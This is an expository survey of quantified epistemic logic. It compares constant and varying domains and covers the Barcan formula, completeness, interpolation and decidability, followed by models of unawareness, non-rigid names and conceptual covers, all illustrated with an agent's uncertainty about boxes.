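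Contingentists appeal to ordinary judgements about existence. *Semantics for Modal Predicate Logic* gives the example of a loaf baked today. The baker could have decided not to bake, and then one would think there would have been no such loaf, rather than a non-concrete one. Contingentists can also say that free logic complicates instantiation only slightly, and that this is worth accepting to avoid non-concrete donkeys. Williamson, however, denies that logic should be neutral about metaphysics. On his approach, a logic's strength and simplicity can count in favour of the metaphysical claims that go with it.

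Bennett calls Linsky and Zalta's view "proxy actualism", because it uses actual objects as proxies for merely possible ones, and finds a similar structure in Alvin Plantinga's metaphysics. She raises a different objection, that such views are not actualist at all because they have to distinguish two domains within the actual world. A necessitist could reply that everyone distinguishes concrete from non-concrete things, and that this does not make the non-concrete things any less actual. But if being concrete plays the whole role that being actual used to play, it is hard to see what the necessitist and the possibilist still disagree about. Bennett's objection applies to the claim that these views are actualist, and necessitism as such does not depend on that claim.

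### Barcan Marcus on varying domains

Barcan (later Ruth Barcan Marcus) objected that Kripke's varying domains do not avoid merely possible things either. As Popescu reconstructs the charge, merely possible things enter Kripke's semantics in two ways. First, "There could have been a talking donkey" is true only if some world contains a talking donkey, which need not exist in the actual world. Second, a free variable can stand for something that does not actually exist. Kripke originally held, for example, that "Sherlock Holmes is bald" could have a truth value on this basis, though he later took fictional characters to be abstract objects.

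Barcan Marcus held that we can refer to a thing only if someone has at some point been acquainted with it, and nobody has ever been acquainted with a merely possible donkey. Quine had asked how to tell the possible fat man in a doorway from the possible bald man there. Barcan Marcus thought one could find a set of properties that only one object could satisfy, but denied that merely putting properties together produces an object. Without an object, there is nothing that could be identical to itself or to anything else.

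Linsky, Zalta and Williamson make a related complaint. Someone who describes a varying-domain model says, in her own language, that there are things in another world's domain that are not in the actual world's. Her quantifiers then seem to range over merely possible things, even if the formal language's quantifiers do not. Cresswell concludes that possible-worlds semantics carries this commitment anyway, so we should choose between constant and varying domains by their simplicity and usefulness. Robert Stalnaker defends varying domains and wants to restrict quantification to what there really is.

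One reply is that a model does not have to contain the things it represents. In Ann's model, d could be the number four. This may not satisfy a metaphysician who wants the semantics to explain what makes it true that there could have been a talking donkey, because a number could not have been a donkey. The reply works better in epistemic logic, where the model only has to represent an agent's information. If u is actual, there is no fourth box, but Ann has not ruled out that there is another box, and d represents it. She is not wondering about any particular merely possible box.

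### From necessity to knowledge

Even if necessitism is true, a constant domain for knowledge would follow only if every alternative an agent considers were a way things could have been. But people are often ignorant of necessary truths. *Reasoning About Knowledge* uses the example of ancient astronomers who did not know that Hesperus, the evening star, was Phosphorus, the morning star. Both are Venus, so if true identities are necessary, the astronomers could not rule out the impossible alternative that Hesperus and Phosphorus were distinct.

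Ann could also be convinced by Williamson's arguments without knowing how many things there are. She would know that, whatever the number was, there had to be that many. A model of her situation needs two accessibility relations, one for necessity and one for knowledge.

| | World u | World u′ | World v | World v′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| Same possibilities as | u′ | u | v′ | v |
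| Ann cannot tell it from | v | v′ | u | u′ |

Let both relations be equivalence relations. The earlier correspondence results apply to each relation separately. The domain is constant along the necessity relation, so BF and CBF are valid for "necessarily". The knowledge relation links u and v, whose domains differ, so neither principle is valid for K. At u it is necessary that there are exactly three things, but Ann does not know that there are.

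A necessitist might reply that Ann's uncertainty about a fourth box is about which things are concrete boxes, not about what there is. A constant domain with a predicate for concrete boxes could then represent it. This is a reasonable account of her uncertainty. But the constant domain also implies that Ann knows how many things there are altogether, concrete or not, and the case for necessitism doesn't explain how she could have learned that.

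Contingentism is not an objection to using a constant domain for Ann, Bob and Carol's card game. The blue card might never have been printed, so a contingentist's model needs a possible world without it. But all three players know that the card is in the deck, so none of them considers such a world possible.

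## Completeness and decidability under each semantics

The axioms for constant domains are simple, adding very little to classical quantifier logic and the propositional logic of knowledge. But a logic with simple axioms can still be hard to work with. Wherever logicians have compared constant with growing domains on interpolation or on algorithms for validity, constant domains have been no easier, and sometimes much harder. Growing domains offer no advantage for S5 agents, because for these agents growing domains are constant.

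### Axioms for constant domains

The following system is complete for S5 knowledge with a constant domain, meaning that it proves every valid formula. The letters s and t stand for variables or names, and names need not be rigid.

| Group | Axioms and rules |
|---|---|
| Propositional logic | All tautologies; from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ |
| Knowledge | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ); Kφ → φ; ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ; from φ, infer Kφ |
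| Quantifiers | ∀xφ → φ(t), with a restriction; from ψ → φ, infer ψ → ∀xφ if x is not free in ψ |
| Identity | t = t; s = t → (φ(s) → φ(t)), with the same restriction |
| Barcan formula | ∀xKφ → K∀xφ |
| Knowledge of inequality | x ≠ y → K(x ≠ y) |

A name may not replace another term, or be replaced, inside the scope of K. Variables may be substituted for one another there because they are rigid. Without this restriction, a clerk who knows that Smith is Smith would automatically know that Smith is Smythe whenever both names belong to the same employee.

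In S5 the axioms in the last two rows are redundant. Prior's proof derives BF. To derive the inequality axiom, suppose x ≠ y. By symmetry, the agent knows that she does not know x = y. She also knows that if x and y were identical she would know it, so she knows that x ≠ y. Without symmetry, both axioms are needed.

Varying domains require replacing the classical instantiation law with that of free logic and dropping the Barcan formula (BF). These changes make the axioms longer but do not prevent a completeness proof. Belardinelli and Lomuscio found finite, complete axiom systems for all the classes of multi-agent systems they studied, including those whose domains change from state to state.

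### Reusing witnesses

A completeness proof must show that every consistent formula has a model, where a formula is consistent if its negation is unprovable. In the usual method, each world w is a consistent set of formulas that contains, for each formula, either the formula or its negation. If w contains ∃xχ(x), it must also contain χ(c) for some variable c, called a witness. The variables available at a world serve as its domain.

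Suppose ¬Kφ is in w. The model must have an alternative v that contains ¬φ and everything the agent knows at w, and v must have its own witnesses. The easy solution is to give v new variables. Fitting's *Model Existence Theorems for Modal and Intuitionistic Logics* (1973) does this by dividing an infinite stock of constants into batches and adding a batch at each step. The domains therefore grow, which suited Fitting's logics because they did not include BF.

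For a constant domain, v must use only the variables of w. Corsi and Orlandelli (2021), in *FOIL with constant domains revisited*, recall that BF makes this possible.

1. Let θ be the conjunction of the finitely many formulas chosen for v so far. The agent cannot rule out θ, so ¬K¬θ is in w.
2. By classical logic, there is always something that satisfies χ if anything does. So the agent cannot rule out that θ is true and there is such a thing: ¬K¬∃x(θ ∧ (∃yχ(y) → χ(x))) is in w.
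3. By BF, in the form ¬K¬∃xφ → ∃x¬K¬φ, the quantifier can move to the front: ∃x¬K¬(θ ∧ (∃yχ(y) → χ(x))) is in w.
4. Since w has witnesses, it has a variable c for this formula. One can therefore add ∃yχ(y) → χ(c) to v without contradicting anything the agent knows.

Repeating this for every χ gives v all its witnesses. The example of Ann's boxes shows why the proof needs BF. None of the three red boxes can be the blue one at her other alternative, so the third step fails and v needs a new individual.

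### The trouble with symmetry

Fitting could not extend his method to S5, or to the weaker logic B, whose accessibility relation is reflexive and symmetric. Symmetry requires any new individual in v to be in w as well, but the construction of w is already finished. A language with quantifiers avoids this problem because BF is then provable and the existing witnesses suffice.

The difficulty returned when Fitting studied first-order intensional logic (FOIL), which has non-rigid terms that may denote different things, or nothing, at different worlds. He axiomatised a quantifier-free part of it, in which BF cannot be written. His proof produced growing domains, which he made constant by giving every world all the individuals. This changed no formula's truth value because the formulas had no quantifiers. The method worked for logics such as S4 but not for those with symmetric or Euclidean accessibility,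 and he left S5 open.

Corsi and Orlandelli solved it with an infinite series of rules. Let f be a non-rigid term and D(f) mean that f denotes something. The rule for formulas with one K is this, where y is not free in A or B:

From A → K(B ∧ D(f) → f ≠ y), infer A → K(B → ¬D(f)).

Since y could be anything in the present domain, the premise means that f denotes nothing in that domain at the alternatives in question. If the domain is constant, f has nothing else to denote.

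Symmetry causes the difficulty, but it also makes these rules unnecessary. In a symmetric logic, A → Kψ is provable exactly when ¬K¬A → ψ is. One can therefore rewrite the premise as (¬K¬A ∧ B ∧ D(f)) → f ≠ y, where f is no longer inside K. Fitting's axioms imply that f then denotes nothing, so (¬K¬A ∧ B) → ¬D(f) follows, and reversing the first step gives the conclusion. His axioms are therefore complete for S5 without the added rules.

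### Interpolation

An interpolant for a valid formula φ → ψ is a formula χ such that φ → χ and χ → ψ are both valid and every predicate and name in χ occurs in both φ and ψ. For example, "a is red and heavy" implies "a is red or blue", and "a is red" is an interpolant. William Craig proved that an interpolant always exists in classical first-order logic. It follows that if a theory fixes what a predicate applies to in terms of other predicates, the predicate can be defined using only those predicates. This is Beth's definability theorem.

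Fitting showed that interpolation holds for growing domains if accessibility is unrestricted (K), reflexive (T), or reflexive and transitive (S4), and noted that Dov Gabbay had already proved this by other means. In *Failures of the interpolation lemma in quantified modal logic* (1979), Fine showed that interpolation fails for constant domains in every logic from K to S5, including these three. In S5 it also fails for varying domains. Beth's theorem fails in the same cases.

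Areces, Blackburn and Marx (2003), in *Repairing the Interpolation Theorem in Quantified Modal Logic*, set out two of Fine's counterexamples. For varying domains, let p and q be sentences without internal structure, and let φ and ψ be:

φ: p ∧ K∀xK(p → E(x))

ψ: q → K∀x¬K¬(q ∧ E(x))

If φ is true at w, then anything that exists at any alternative exists wherever p is true, and so exists at w. If q is also true at w, then ψ is true, because w is accessible from every alternative and everything that exists at those alternatives also exists at w. Thus φ → ψ is valid in S5. Since φ and ψ share no predicates except identity, an interpolant χ could contain only K, quantifiers, identity and the connectives.

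Such a χ would have to be true at exactly the worlds from which nothing is missing. If nothing is missing from w, then φ is true at w when p is true only at w, so χ is true at w too. Conversely, if χ is true at w, then ψ is true there under every interpretation of q. In particular, ψ is true at w when q is true only at w, and this requires everything at every alternative to exist at w.

No formula can express that nothing is missing from a world, as a model with infinitely many individuals shows. Let the individuals be the natural numbers, and let all worlds be accessible from one another. One world contains every number, and the domains of the other worlds are all the infinite sets of numbers that leave out infinitely many. A formula's variables stand for only finitely many numbers, and every pattern of presence and absence among finitely many numbers occurs at some accessible world. There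 are also always more numbers to choose from. A sentence whose only predicate is identity therefore has the same truth value at every world, even though only the first world lacks nothing.

With a constant domain nothing can be missing, but a similar problem arises for predicates. Let a theory consist of two axioms:

p → ¬K¬∀x(Red(x) → K(p → ¬Red(x)))

¬p → K∃x(Red(x) ∧ K(¬p → Red(x)))

If p is true at w, then at some alternative nothing that is red at w is red. If p is false at w, then at every alternative something that is red at w is also red there. So p is true exactly when, for all Ann knows, none of the boxes that are actually red is red. Given the theory, what is red at each world determines the truth value of p, but Fine proved that no formula with Red as its only predicate defines p.

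The obvious definition, ∀x(Red(x) → ¬K Red(x)), is too weak. Suppose boxes a and b are both red, and Ann knows only that at least one of them is. The formula is true because she does not know of either box that it is red, but she can rule out that neither is. The definition has to compare everything that is red at a single alternative with what is red at the actual world. Once K shifts evaluation to another world, there is no way to refer back to the actual one.

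Areces and colleagues restore interpolation by adding operators from hybrid logic, which can name worlds. The operator ↓w names the current world w, and @w returns to it. The missing interpolant for varying domains is ↓w.K∀x@wE(x), which is true when everything that exists at any alternative also exists at the current world. With these operators, interpolation holds for constant, growing, shrinking and varying domains, over a wide range of accessibility conditions, including those of S5.

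In *Deciding the Existence of Interpolants and Definitions in First-Order Modal Logic*, Kurucz, Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2023) find that extending the logics in this way makes them undecidable, even when the original fragment was decidable. They instead keep the original language and ask whether a given implication has an interpolant. For constant-domain S5 with a single variable, this question is decidable, but it is roughly one exponential harder than validity.

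Intuitionistic logic, whose models have states of information rather than an agent's alternatives, follows the same pattern. Interpolation holds when new objects can appear as information grows, but fails when the domain is constant. *Failure of interpolation in the intuitionistic logic of constant domains* (Mints, Olkhovikov and Urquhart, 2012) gives a counterexample. Gabbay had claimed that interpolation holds in this case too, and Fine had contrasted his own results with that claim.

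### Undecidability and its source

A logic is decidable if some algorithm determines, for every formula, whether it is valid. First-order logic is undecidable, and every quantified epistemic logic contains it, so the full logics are undecidable whether their domains are constant or varying. Belardinelli and Lomuscio point out that engineers often need only to check whether a formula is true in the model of one particular system, which is easier. If that model is finite, an algorithm can compute the answer.

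Restricting the language can make validity decidable, but restrictions that work for first-order logic often fail once K is present. With only one-place predicates, first-order logic is decidable. Kripke showed that constant-domain modal logic is not, because a formula such as

¬K¬(P(x) ∧ Q(y))

can do the work of a two-place predicate. To represent any relation between individuals, give the agent one alternative for each related pair, with P true only of the first member and Q only of the second. The formula is then true of exactly the related pairs.

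### Binding quantifiers to K

One way to limit the power of K is to allow quantifiers only in fixed combinations with it. Wang's operator, which amounts to ∃xK, is one such combination and can express, for instance, "I know a theorem of which I do not know any proof". Wang proved that, without identity, the logic of this operator over growing domains is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can decide it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and that it is as hard as any problem of that kind. Ordinary propositional modal logic with no conditions on accessibility has the same complexity.

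*Bundled fragments of first-order modal logic* (Padmanabha, Ramanujam and Wang 2018) compares this combination with ∀xK. *Decision Problem of Some Bundled Fragments* (Liu 2022) lists results for the reverse orders as well. Each row of the table concerns a language whose only combination is the one given, with no conditions on the accessibility relation.

| Combination | Growing domains | Constant domain |
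|---|---|---|
| ∃xK | decidable | decidable |
| ∀xK | decidable | undecidable |
| K∃x | decidable | open in Liu's list |
| K∀x | decidable | undecidable |

If a language allows quantifiers only in the form ∃xK, its satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete over both growing and constant domains. Allowing ∀xK as well keeps the problem PSPACE-complete over growing domains. Over constant domains, ∀xK makes it undecidable, even with only one-place predicates.

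The undecidability proof translates first-order sentences by replacing ∀x with ∀xK and ∃x with ∃x¬K¬, so each quantifier moves the evaluation one step along the accessibility relation. With a constant domain, the quantifiers range over the same individuals after every step, and additional formulas make the final worlds agree on which pairs are related. If domains can grow, later quantifiers may range over more individuals than earlier ones, so the translation no longer works.

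For growing domains, Padmanabha and colleagues give a procedure that tries to build a model step by step, adding a new individual whenever a formula requires one. A constant domain rules this out, because a new individual would also have to exist at all the earlier worlds. If ∀xKφ is true at one of those worlds, the new individual must satisfy φ at every alternative to that world, which may require yet more individuals. In the language with ∃xK alone, this cannot happen, and one can calculate in advance how many individuals the model needs. The same formulas of this language are valid over growing and constant domains. BF cannot be written in it, but adding identity makes the difference between the two kinds of domain expressible again.

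Combinations of these operators are harder to classify. *Are Bundles Good Deals for FOML?* (2022) classifies them as decidable, undecidable or lacking the finite model property, meaning that some satisfiable formulas have only infinite models. One case over growing domains remained open, the language with both ∃xK and K∃x. *A Decidable Bundled Fragment of First-Order Modal Logic Without Finite Model Property* (2025) shows that this language is decidable even though it lacks the finite model property.

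For S5 agents, however, Wang showed that even the ∃xK fragment is undecidable. Any first-order sentence can be translated into this fragment by putting K in front of each atomic formula and replacing every ∃x with ∃xK. An S5 agent has introspection, meaning she always knows what she knows and what she does not know, so the K added after each quantifier makes no difference. The translation is therefore equivalent to an ordinary first-order sentence about what she knows of each individual. A procedure for deciding all such sentences would also decide first-order logic, which is undecidable.

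### One free variable under K

The monodic fragment allows at most one free variable in any formula that begins with K. It includes ∀x K Red(x) and K ∀x Red(x), but not the formula that imitated a two-place predicate, which has both x and y free inside K. Restricting the fragment further to a decidable part of first-order logic, such as one-place predicates or two variables, usually gives a decidable logic under both constant and growing domains. Unlike Wang's fragment, the restricted logic remains decidable for S5.

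Monodic formulas need no separate decision method for varying domains. *Are Bundles Good Deals for FOML?* notes that one can translate them into formulas over a constant domain that are satisfiable in the same cases. Relativising quantifiers to an existence predicate E does this. The result is still monodic, because adding E(x) never puts a second free variable under K. For a single S5 agent, the premise K∃xE(x) ensures that E is never empty. An algorithm for constant domains can therefore also decide what follows from Ann's uncertainty about a fourth box. This translation does not work for combinations such as ∃xK, because ∃xKφ becomes ∃x(E(x) ∧ Kφ), which separates the quantifier from K.

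For a long time, these results did not cover non-rigid names, definite descriptions such as "the president", or counting statements such as "there are exactly forty employees". In a language without these expressions or identity, one can always add a twin of an existing individual to a model, with the same properties at every world, without changing the truth value of any formula. But two twins cannot both be the president, so an algorithm for a language with these expressions has to keep track of how many individuals of each kind there are.

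*Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (Artale, Hampson and colleagues, 2025) does this for several monodic fragments. In the guarded fragment, every quantifier is restricted by an atomic formula that contains all the free variables of the formula in the quantifier's scope. The table gives the exact complexity of validity.

| Accessibility | Domains | One variable | Two variables and counting | Guarded |
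|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5, one or more agents | constant | coNExpTime | coNExpTime | 2ExpTime |
| No conditions | constant | coNExpTime | coNExpTime | 2ExpTime |
| No conditions | growing | PSPACE | coNExpTime | 2ExpTime |

CoNExpTime means one can check a suitable countermodel to an invalid formula in exponential time, and 2ExpTime allows doubly exponential time. The choice of domain affects only the one-variable case. Growing domains are probably easier there, since most theorists expect PSPACE to be the smaller class.

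Fewer cases are known to be decidable if some premises must hold at every world, which amounts to making them common knowledge, as the rules of a card game usually are. The problem remains decidable for one S5 agent, but it is undecidable for two or more, even with a single variable. It is also undecidable with a constant domain and no conditions on accessibility. Artale and colleagues leave the case of growing domains open.

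One validity problem is undecidable with a constant domain but decidable with growing domains. It concerns models in which every path along the accessibility relation ends, and its language has an extra operator for what holds at all worlds reachable in any number of steps. The running time of the algorithm for growing domains can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. These models do not fit knowledge, because its accessibility relation is reflexive, so a path can stay at a single world forever. They are better suited to processes that must eventually stop.

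## Unknown existence, unawareness and unrecognised identity

So far, an agent has counted as ignorant of an individual only when it was missing from one of her alternatives. But saying that Ann does not know about a box, d, could mean at least three things. Perhaps a colleague told her that d was on its way, and she does not know whether it survived the journey. Perhaps d is in the locked cellar and she has never come across it. Or perhaps she saw d in the front office and later saw it in the back room without realising that it was the same box. We call these conditions open existence, unawareness and unrecognised identity, respectively.

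Unknown existence, unawareness and unrecognised identity can each occur without the others. Ann can think about the box her colleague mentioned while being unsure whether it still exists. A large prime number that nobody has ever written down exists at all of everyone's alternatives, but nobody has been aware of it. Someone who has seen box d twice is aware of it and knows that it exists, even if she thinks she has seen two boxes.

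### Open existence

It is open for an agent whether x exists if x exists at some of her alternatives and is missing from others:

¬KE(x) ∧ ¬K¬E(x)

This is never true in a constant-domain model. With varying domains, it is true of d at world v in Ann's two-world model, where there are four boxes and she has missed one. But it is also true of her cousin, who is missing at sea. Ann has known her cousin for years and can wonder whether he is alive. She has never come across d, so she can only ask whether there is a fourth box. Only an onlooker who can pick out d can report that, for all Ann knows, d does not exist.

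The formula does not distinguish the two cases because K depends only on what is true at Ann's alternatives. To distinguish them, a model must also specify which individuals she is aware of.

### A domain for each agent

One way to do this is to give every agent a separate domain, as Belardinelli and Lomuscio do. Let Ann be agent 1 and Bob agent 2. The quantifier ∀₁ ranges over Ann's domain and ∀₂ over Bob's. Adm₁(x) means that x belongs to Ann's domain.

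In Belardinelli and Lomuscio's basic systems, an agent's domain is the same in every global state. BF and CBF are then valid for any agents i and j, in the form ∀ᵢxKⱼφ ↔ Kⱼ∀ᵢxφ. Ann therefore knows, of each thing, whether it is in Bob's domain. Belardinelli and Lomuscio find this too strong even on their external reading of knowledge. They introduced separate domains because each agent has limited access to what there is, and this motivation makes little sense if all the agents know each other's domains.

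Letting each agent's domain vary freely from state to state removes these principles, but it also removes Ann's knowledge of her own domain, which Belardinelli and Lomuscio consider just as unwelcome. Their solution is to require that an agent's domain be the same whenever its local state is the same. They call such systems regular. *Quantified Epistemic Logics with Flexible Terms* points out that ∀₁xK₁φ ↔ K₁∀₁xφ is valid exactly when Ann's domain meets this condition. Ann then knows what is in her own domain but may not know what is in Bob's.

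Suppose Bob can tell states s and t apart and Ann cannot. Boxes a, b and c are red in both states, and d is blue.

| | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's domain | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| Bob's domain | a, b, c, d | a, b, c |

In t, Ann knows of each box in Bob's domain that it is red, but she does not know that every box in his domain is red. In s, she knows that everything in Bob's domain is in Bob's domain, but she does not know of d that it is in his domain. BF and CBF therefore fail for what Ann knows about Bob's domain, as they did in her original model. The formula ∃₂x¬Adm₁(x) is true in s and false in t, so Ann is unsure whether Bob is considering anything that she is not. Board and Chung give nearly the same doubt as an example of what a theory of unawareness should be able to express.

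Ann cannot have this doubt about the world as a whole. If we add a quantifier over all the individuals in the system, a collection that is the same in every state, then whether anything lies outside Ann's domain depends only on that collection and her domain. Neither changes from one of her alternatives to another, so she knows whether anything lies outside her domain. One could add an artificial agent whose domain in each state consists of the boxes that exist there, and let Ann be unsure about that domain. This would make the doubt possible, but it would also reintroduce varying domains.

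An agent's domain also differs from what the agent is aware of, and Belardinelli and Lomuscio say they are not offering a theory of awareness. In one of their examples, an agent knows of each horse in her domain that it does not fly. She has also studied the Greek classics and knows that Pegasus is a flying horse. This is consistent because Pegasus is outside her domain, although she is clearly aware of Pegasus.

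A description such as "the heaviest box" may pick out a in one state and d in another that Ann cannot distinguish from the first. In the first state, the heaviest box is one of those she considers, but she does not know that it is. An additional condition can exclude such cases by requiring that whatever a description picks out stays in her domain throughout her alternatives.

### Awareness of objects

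Board and Chung want to distinguish what an agent is unaware of from what she simply does not know. If being unaware of φ meant not knowing φ and not knowing that one does not know it, an S5 agent would never be unaware of anything, because whenever she does not know φ, she knows that she does not know it.

Weakening S5 does not help much. As Board and Chung report, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved in 1998 that standard models leave almost no room for unawareness if it is to meet three conditions:

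- An agent who is unaware of φ does not know φ, and does not know that she does not know it.
- An agent who is unaware of φ is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- No agent knows of a specific φ that she is unaware of it.

If agents know whatever is true at every world, these conditions imply that they are aware of everything. If agents know the consequences of what they know, the conditions imply that an agent who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

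Board and Chung therefore add to each world of a varying-domain model a separate set of the individuals that the agent is aware of. Aφ is true if this set contains every individual that a free variable in φ stands for. K again stands for implicit knowledge, and explicit knowledge, Xφ, is defined as Aφ ∧ Kφ.

The three conditions now hold, provided that only truths can be known. The first two hold because φ, ¬Aφ and ¬Xφ have the same free variables, so an agent who is unaware of one of these formulas is unaware of them all. For the third, suppose that Ann explicitly knew that she was unaware of φ. Explicit knowledge requires her to be aware of the individuals in question, so she would be aware of φ. But since what she knows is true, she would also be unaware of φ, which is a contradiction. If false beliefs were allowed, she could wrongly believe that she was unaware of something.

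It follows that Ann cannot explicitly know, of the box in the cellar, that she is unaware of it. But she can know that there is a box she is unaware of. That sentence has no free variables, so lack of awareness cannot prevent her from knowing it. If the owner reliably tells her that the building contains a box she has never come across, then each of her alternatives contains such a box, though not necessarily the same one. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo 2009) gives a more practical example. A family doctor can know that specialists have heard of something that would help her patient and that she has not heard of herself.

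Like the legislator considering a bill of rights, Ann may also be unsure whether there is anything she is unaware of. That requires varying domains if she is an S5 agent who knows what she is aware of. Halpern and Rêgo came to a similar conclusion using a logic in which agents are aware of sentences instead of objects, and ∀xAx means that the agent is aware of every sentence. Their earlier version used the same language at every world. Since an agent was aware of the same sentences at all her alternatives, ∀xAx had the same truth value at all of them, and she could not be unsure about it. In the revised version, each world has its own language. The agent is still aware of the same sentences at all her alternatives, but some of them have additional sentences, which amounts to a varying domain of sentences.

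Halpern and Rêgo can define awareness in terms of K because a sentence outside a world's language has no truth value at that world. An agent is aware of φ if K(φ ∨ ¬φ) is true, that is, if φ belongs to the language at all her alternatives. Awareness of individuals needs a separate component, because the same definition would not work for them. If sentences about absent individuals had no truth value, K(Blue(x) ∨ ¬Blue(x)) would be true only if x existed at all of Ann's alternatives, so she would count as unaware of her missing cousin.

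Each approach has a drawback. According to Ågotnes and Alechina, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness*, quantifying over sentences makes Halpern and Rêgo's logic undecidable. Board and Chung's approach leaves out unawareness of concepts, because its agents are aware of every sentence without free variables. If "virus" is a predicate, someone who lived before the discovery of viruses counts as aware of the sentence "Some viruses are harmless". Board and Chung argue that unawareness of a fact usually comes from unawareness of some object in it, such as a loophole in a law, and they also count gravity and proof techniques as objects. This is plausible for loopholes, but it works for concepts only if the modeller represents them as individuals.

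Halpern and Rêgo describe a related logic by Giacomo Sillari as a logic of awareness of objects, much like Board and Chung's, but Board and Chung say that Sillari's logic assigns each agent a list of formulas. Economists often use another approach, in which agents are aware of events (sets of states). *Two models of unawareness* (Board, Chung and Schipper 2010) shows that models of this kind can be embedded in object-based ones, and *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday 2024) defines awareness of events on a space of partial states.

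Board and Chung's models cannot express that Ann sees the box in two rooms without realising that it is the same box. In these models, awareness is a relation between an agent and an object, so if x and y stand for the same box, Ann is aware of x if and only if she is aware of y.

### Knowing that things are different

In a constant-domain model, agents always know that different individuals are different. Suppose x ≠ y is true at w under an assignment g. Then g assigns different individuals to x and y. The assignment stays the same at every alternative to w, and whether two individuals are identical does not depend on the world, so x ≠ y is true at every alternative. Therefore K(x ≠ y) is true at w. The same argument with = in place of ≠ shows that agents know all true identities between variables.

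This proof uses no condition on accessibility, so it also applies to agents with poor introspection, and it does not use BF. It relies on variables being rigid and identity meaning the same at every world. A constant domain ensures the latter because the values of x and y exist at every world. If domains vary, the result depends on how the semantics treats identity when an individual is absent. The table shows what Ann knows about things that exist at the actual world.

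| If x or y is absent, x = y is | She knows true identities | She knows true differences |
|---|---|---|
| true if x and y stand for the same individual, and otherwise false | always | always |
| false | only for things she knows to exist | always |
| without a truth value | only for things she knows to exist | only for things she knows to exist |

Suppose that v is the actual world in Ann's two-world model, so that boxes a and d both exist. At u, d does not exist. If identities involving things absent from a world are false there, a = d is false at both worlds, so Ann knows that a and d are different. She still does not know that d = d, but only because she does not know that d exists.

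This policy also breaks the principle x ≠ y → K(x ≠ y) for things that do not exist. Let u be actual, and let x and y both stand for d. Then x ≠ y is true at u but not at v, which Ann cannot rule out. The version restricted to existing things, ∀x∀y(x ≠ y → K(x ≠ y)), remains valid.

So only the last policy in the table prevents Ann from knowing that two existing boxes are different, and it does so only because one of them may not exist. No policy provides an alternative in which one actual box has become two, or two have become one.

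### One box in two rooms

Suppose Ann knows from a reliable inventory that the building contains exactly two boxes, one heavy and one light. They look the same, and their serial numbers, b and c, are on the underside, where she cannot see them. In the morning she lifts the box in the front office and finds that it is heavy. In the afternoon she sees a box through the window of the back room. It is the same box, b, which someone has moved, but for all Ann knows, it could be the other one. She cannot tell these four worlds apart, and World 1 is actual.

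| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front office, morning | b | b | c | c |
| Back room, afternoon | b | c | b | c |
| Heavy | b | b | c | c |

The domain contains b and c at every world, so Ann has no doubts about what exists. If x and y both stand for b, she knows that x = y. But b is light at Worlds 3 and 4, and c is light at Worlds 1 and 2, so in the model there is no box she knows to be heavy, which is odd because she has just lifted one of them.

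Non-rigid names can express her question. Let "Front" name whichever box was in the front office in the morning, and "Back" whichever is in the back room in the afternoon. Front = Back is true at Worlds 1 and 4 and false at Worlds 2 and 3, so Ann does not know whether it is true. She knows that Front is heavy but not that Back is heavy.

Belardinelli and Lomuscio use names of this kind in a model of four armies on a grid. One commander learns that an unidentified enemy unit is at (2, 2). Her first unit is at (−3, −3), about 7.1 away, and the range of fire is 8. She therefore knows that some enemy unit can hit hers, but she does not know this of any particular enemy unit, because she cannot tell which of the enemy's five units is at (2, 2).

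Wei (2019), in *Call Me by Your Name*, presents a logic by Wang and Jeremy Seligman with an operator for combining such names with knowledge of a particular thing. The formula [x := t]φ means that φ is true when x stands for whatever t names at the current world. Suppose Charles sees Bob kill Adam, and Dave reads about it in the news the next day. Charles knows of the two men that one killed the other, [x := Bob][y := Adam]K(x killed y), though he may not know their names, whereas Dave knows that Bob killed Adam, K(Bob killed Adam), though he may not know who either of them is.

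For Ann, K(Front = Back) is false at World 1, but [x := Front][y := Back]K(x = y) is true, because x and y both stand for b once they are assigned. Non-rigid names can therefore represent her ignorance of whether a sentence is true, but this ignorance no longer appears when the formula describes what she knows of the box itself.

### Conceptual covers

Aloni's *Knowing-who in quantified epistemic logic* changes what variables range over. Two cards, the Ace of Hearts and the Ace of Spades, lie face down in front of you. You know that the Ace of Hearts wins ten dollars, but not whether it is on the left or the right. On Aloni's account, you know which card wins if the cards are identified by suit, as when someone asks about the rules, but not if they are identified by position, as when you have to pick one.

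Each of these methods is a conceptual cover, which is formally a set of functions from worlds to individuals such that, at every world, each individual is the value of exactly one function. Every variable has an index that assigns it a cover. The variable ranges over the functions in that cover, but at any world it stands for a function's value there, which is an ordinary individual such as a card.

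Front and Back do not form a cover by themselves, because at World 1 they count b twice and leave out c. But Front and "the box that is not Front" do, as do Back and "the box that is not Back". The serial numbers form another cover. Now the question of whether Ann knows of the box in the back room that it is heavy has three answers:

- **By the morning's sighting, yes.** The function that picks out b at World 1 is Front, and Front is heavy at all four worlds.
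- **By the afternoon's sighting, no.** The function is now Back, which is light at Worlds 2 and 3.
- **By serial number, no.** b is light at Worlds 3 and 4.

Aloni treats an example of Quine's in the same way. Ralph believes that a man he saw in a brown hat is a spy, and that a man he saw at the beach is not. Both men are Bernard Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy depends on the cover, and one can report both beliefs without implying that Ralph contradicts himself.

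Within a single cover, agents still know which things are identical and which are different. Two functions in a cover that have the same value at one world must be the same function, since otherwise that individual would be counted twice. Across covers, agents may not know whether things are identical. If x ranges over the morning's cover and y over the afternoon's, x = y can be true at World 1 and false at World 2, so Ann may not know that it is true. Similarly, if x ranges over positions and y over suits, ∀x∀y¬K¬(x = y) expresses that you do not know which card is which. With rigid variables and two cards, this formula would always be false, because you would know that the cards are different.

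Aloni proves that if there is only one cover, the valid formulas are the same as in ordinary constant-domain logic, because one can treat the functions in the cover as the individuals. The choice of cover also makes no difference to formulas without free variables inside the scope of K. BF remains valid for each cover, because all the worlds share a domain. So with conceptual covers, Ann can be unsure whether she has seen one box or two, but not whether there is a third box in the building.

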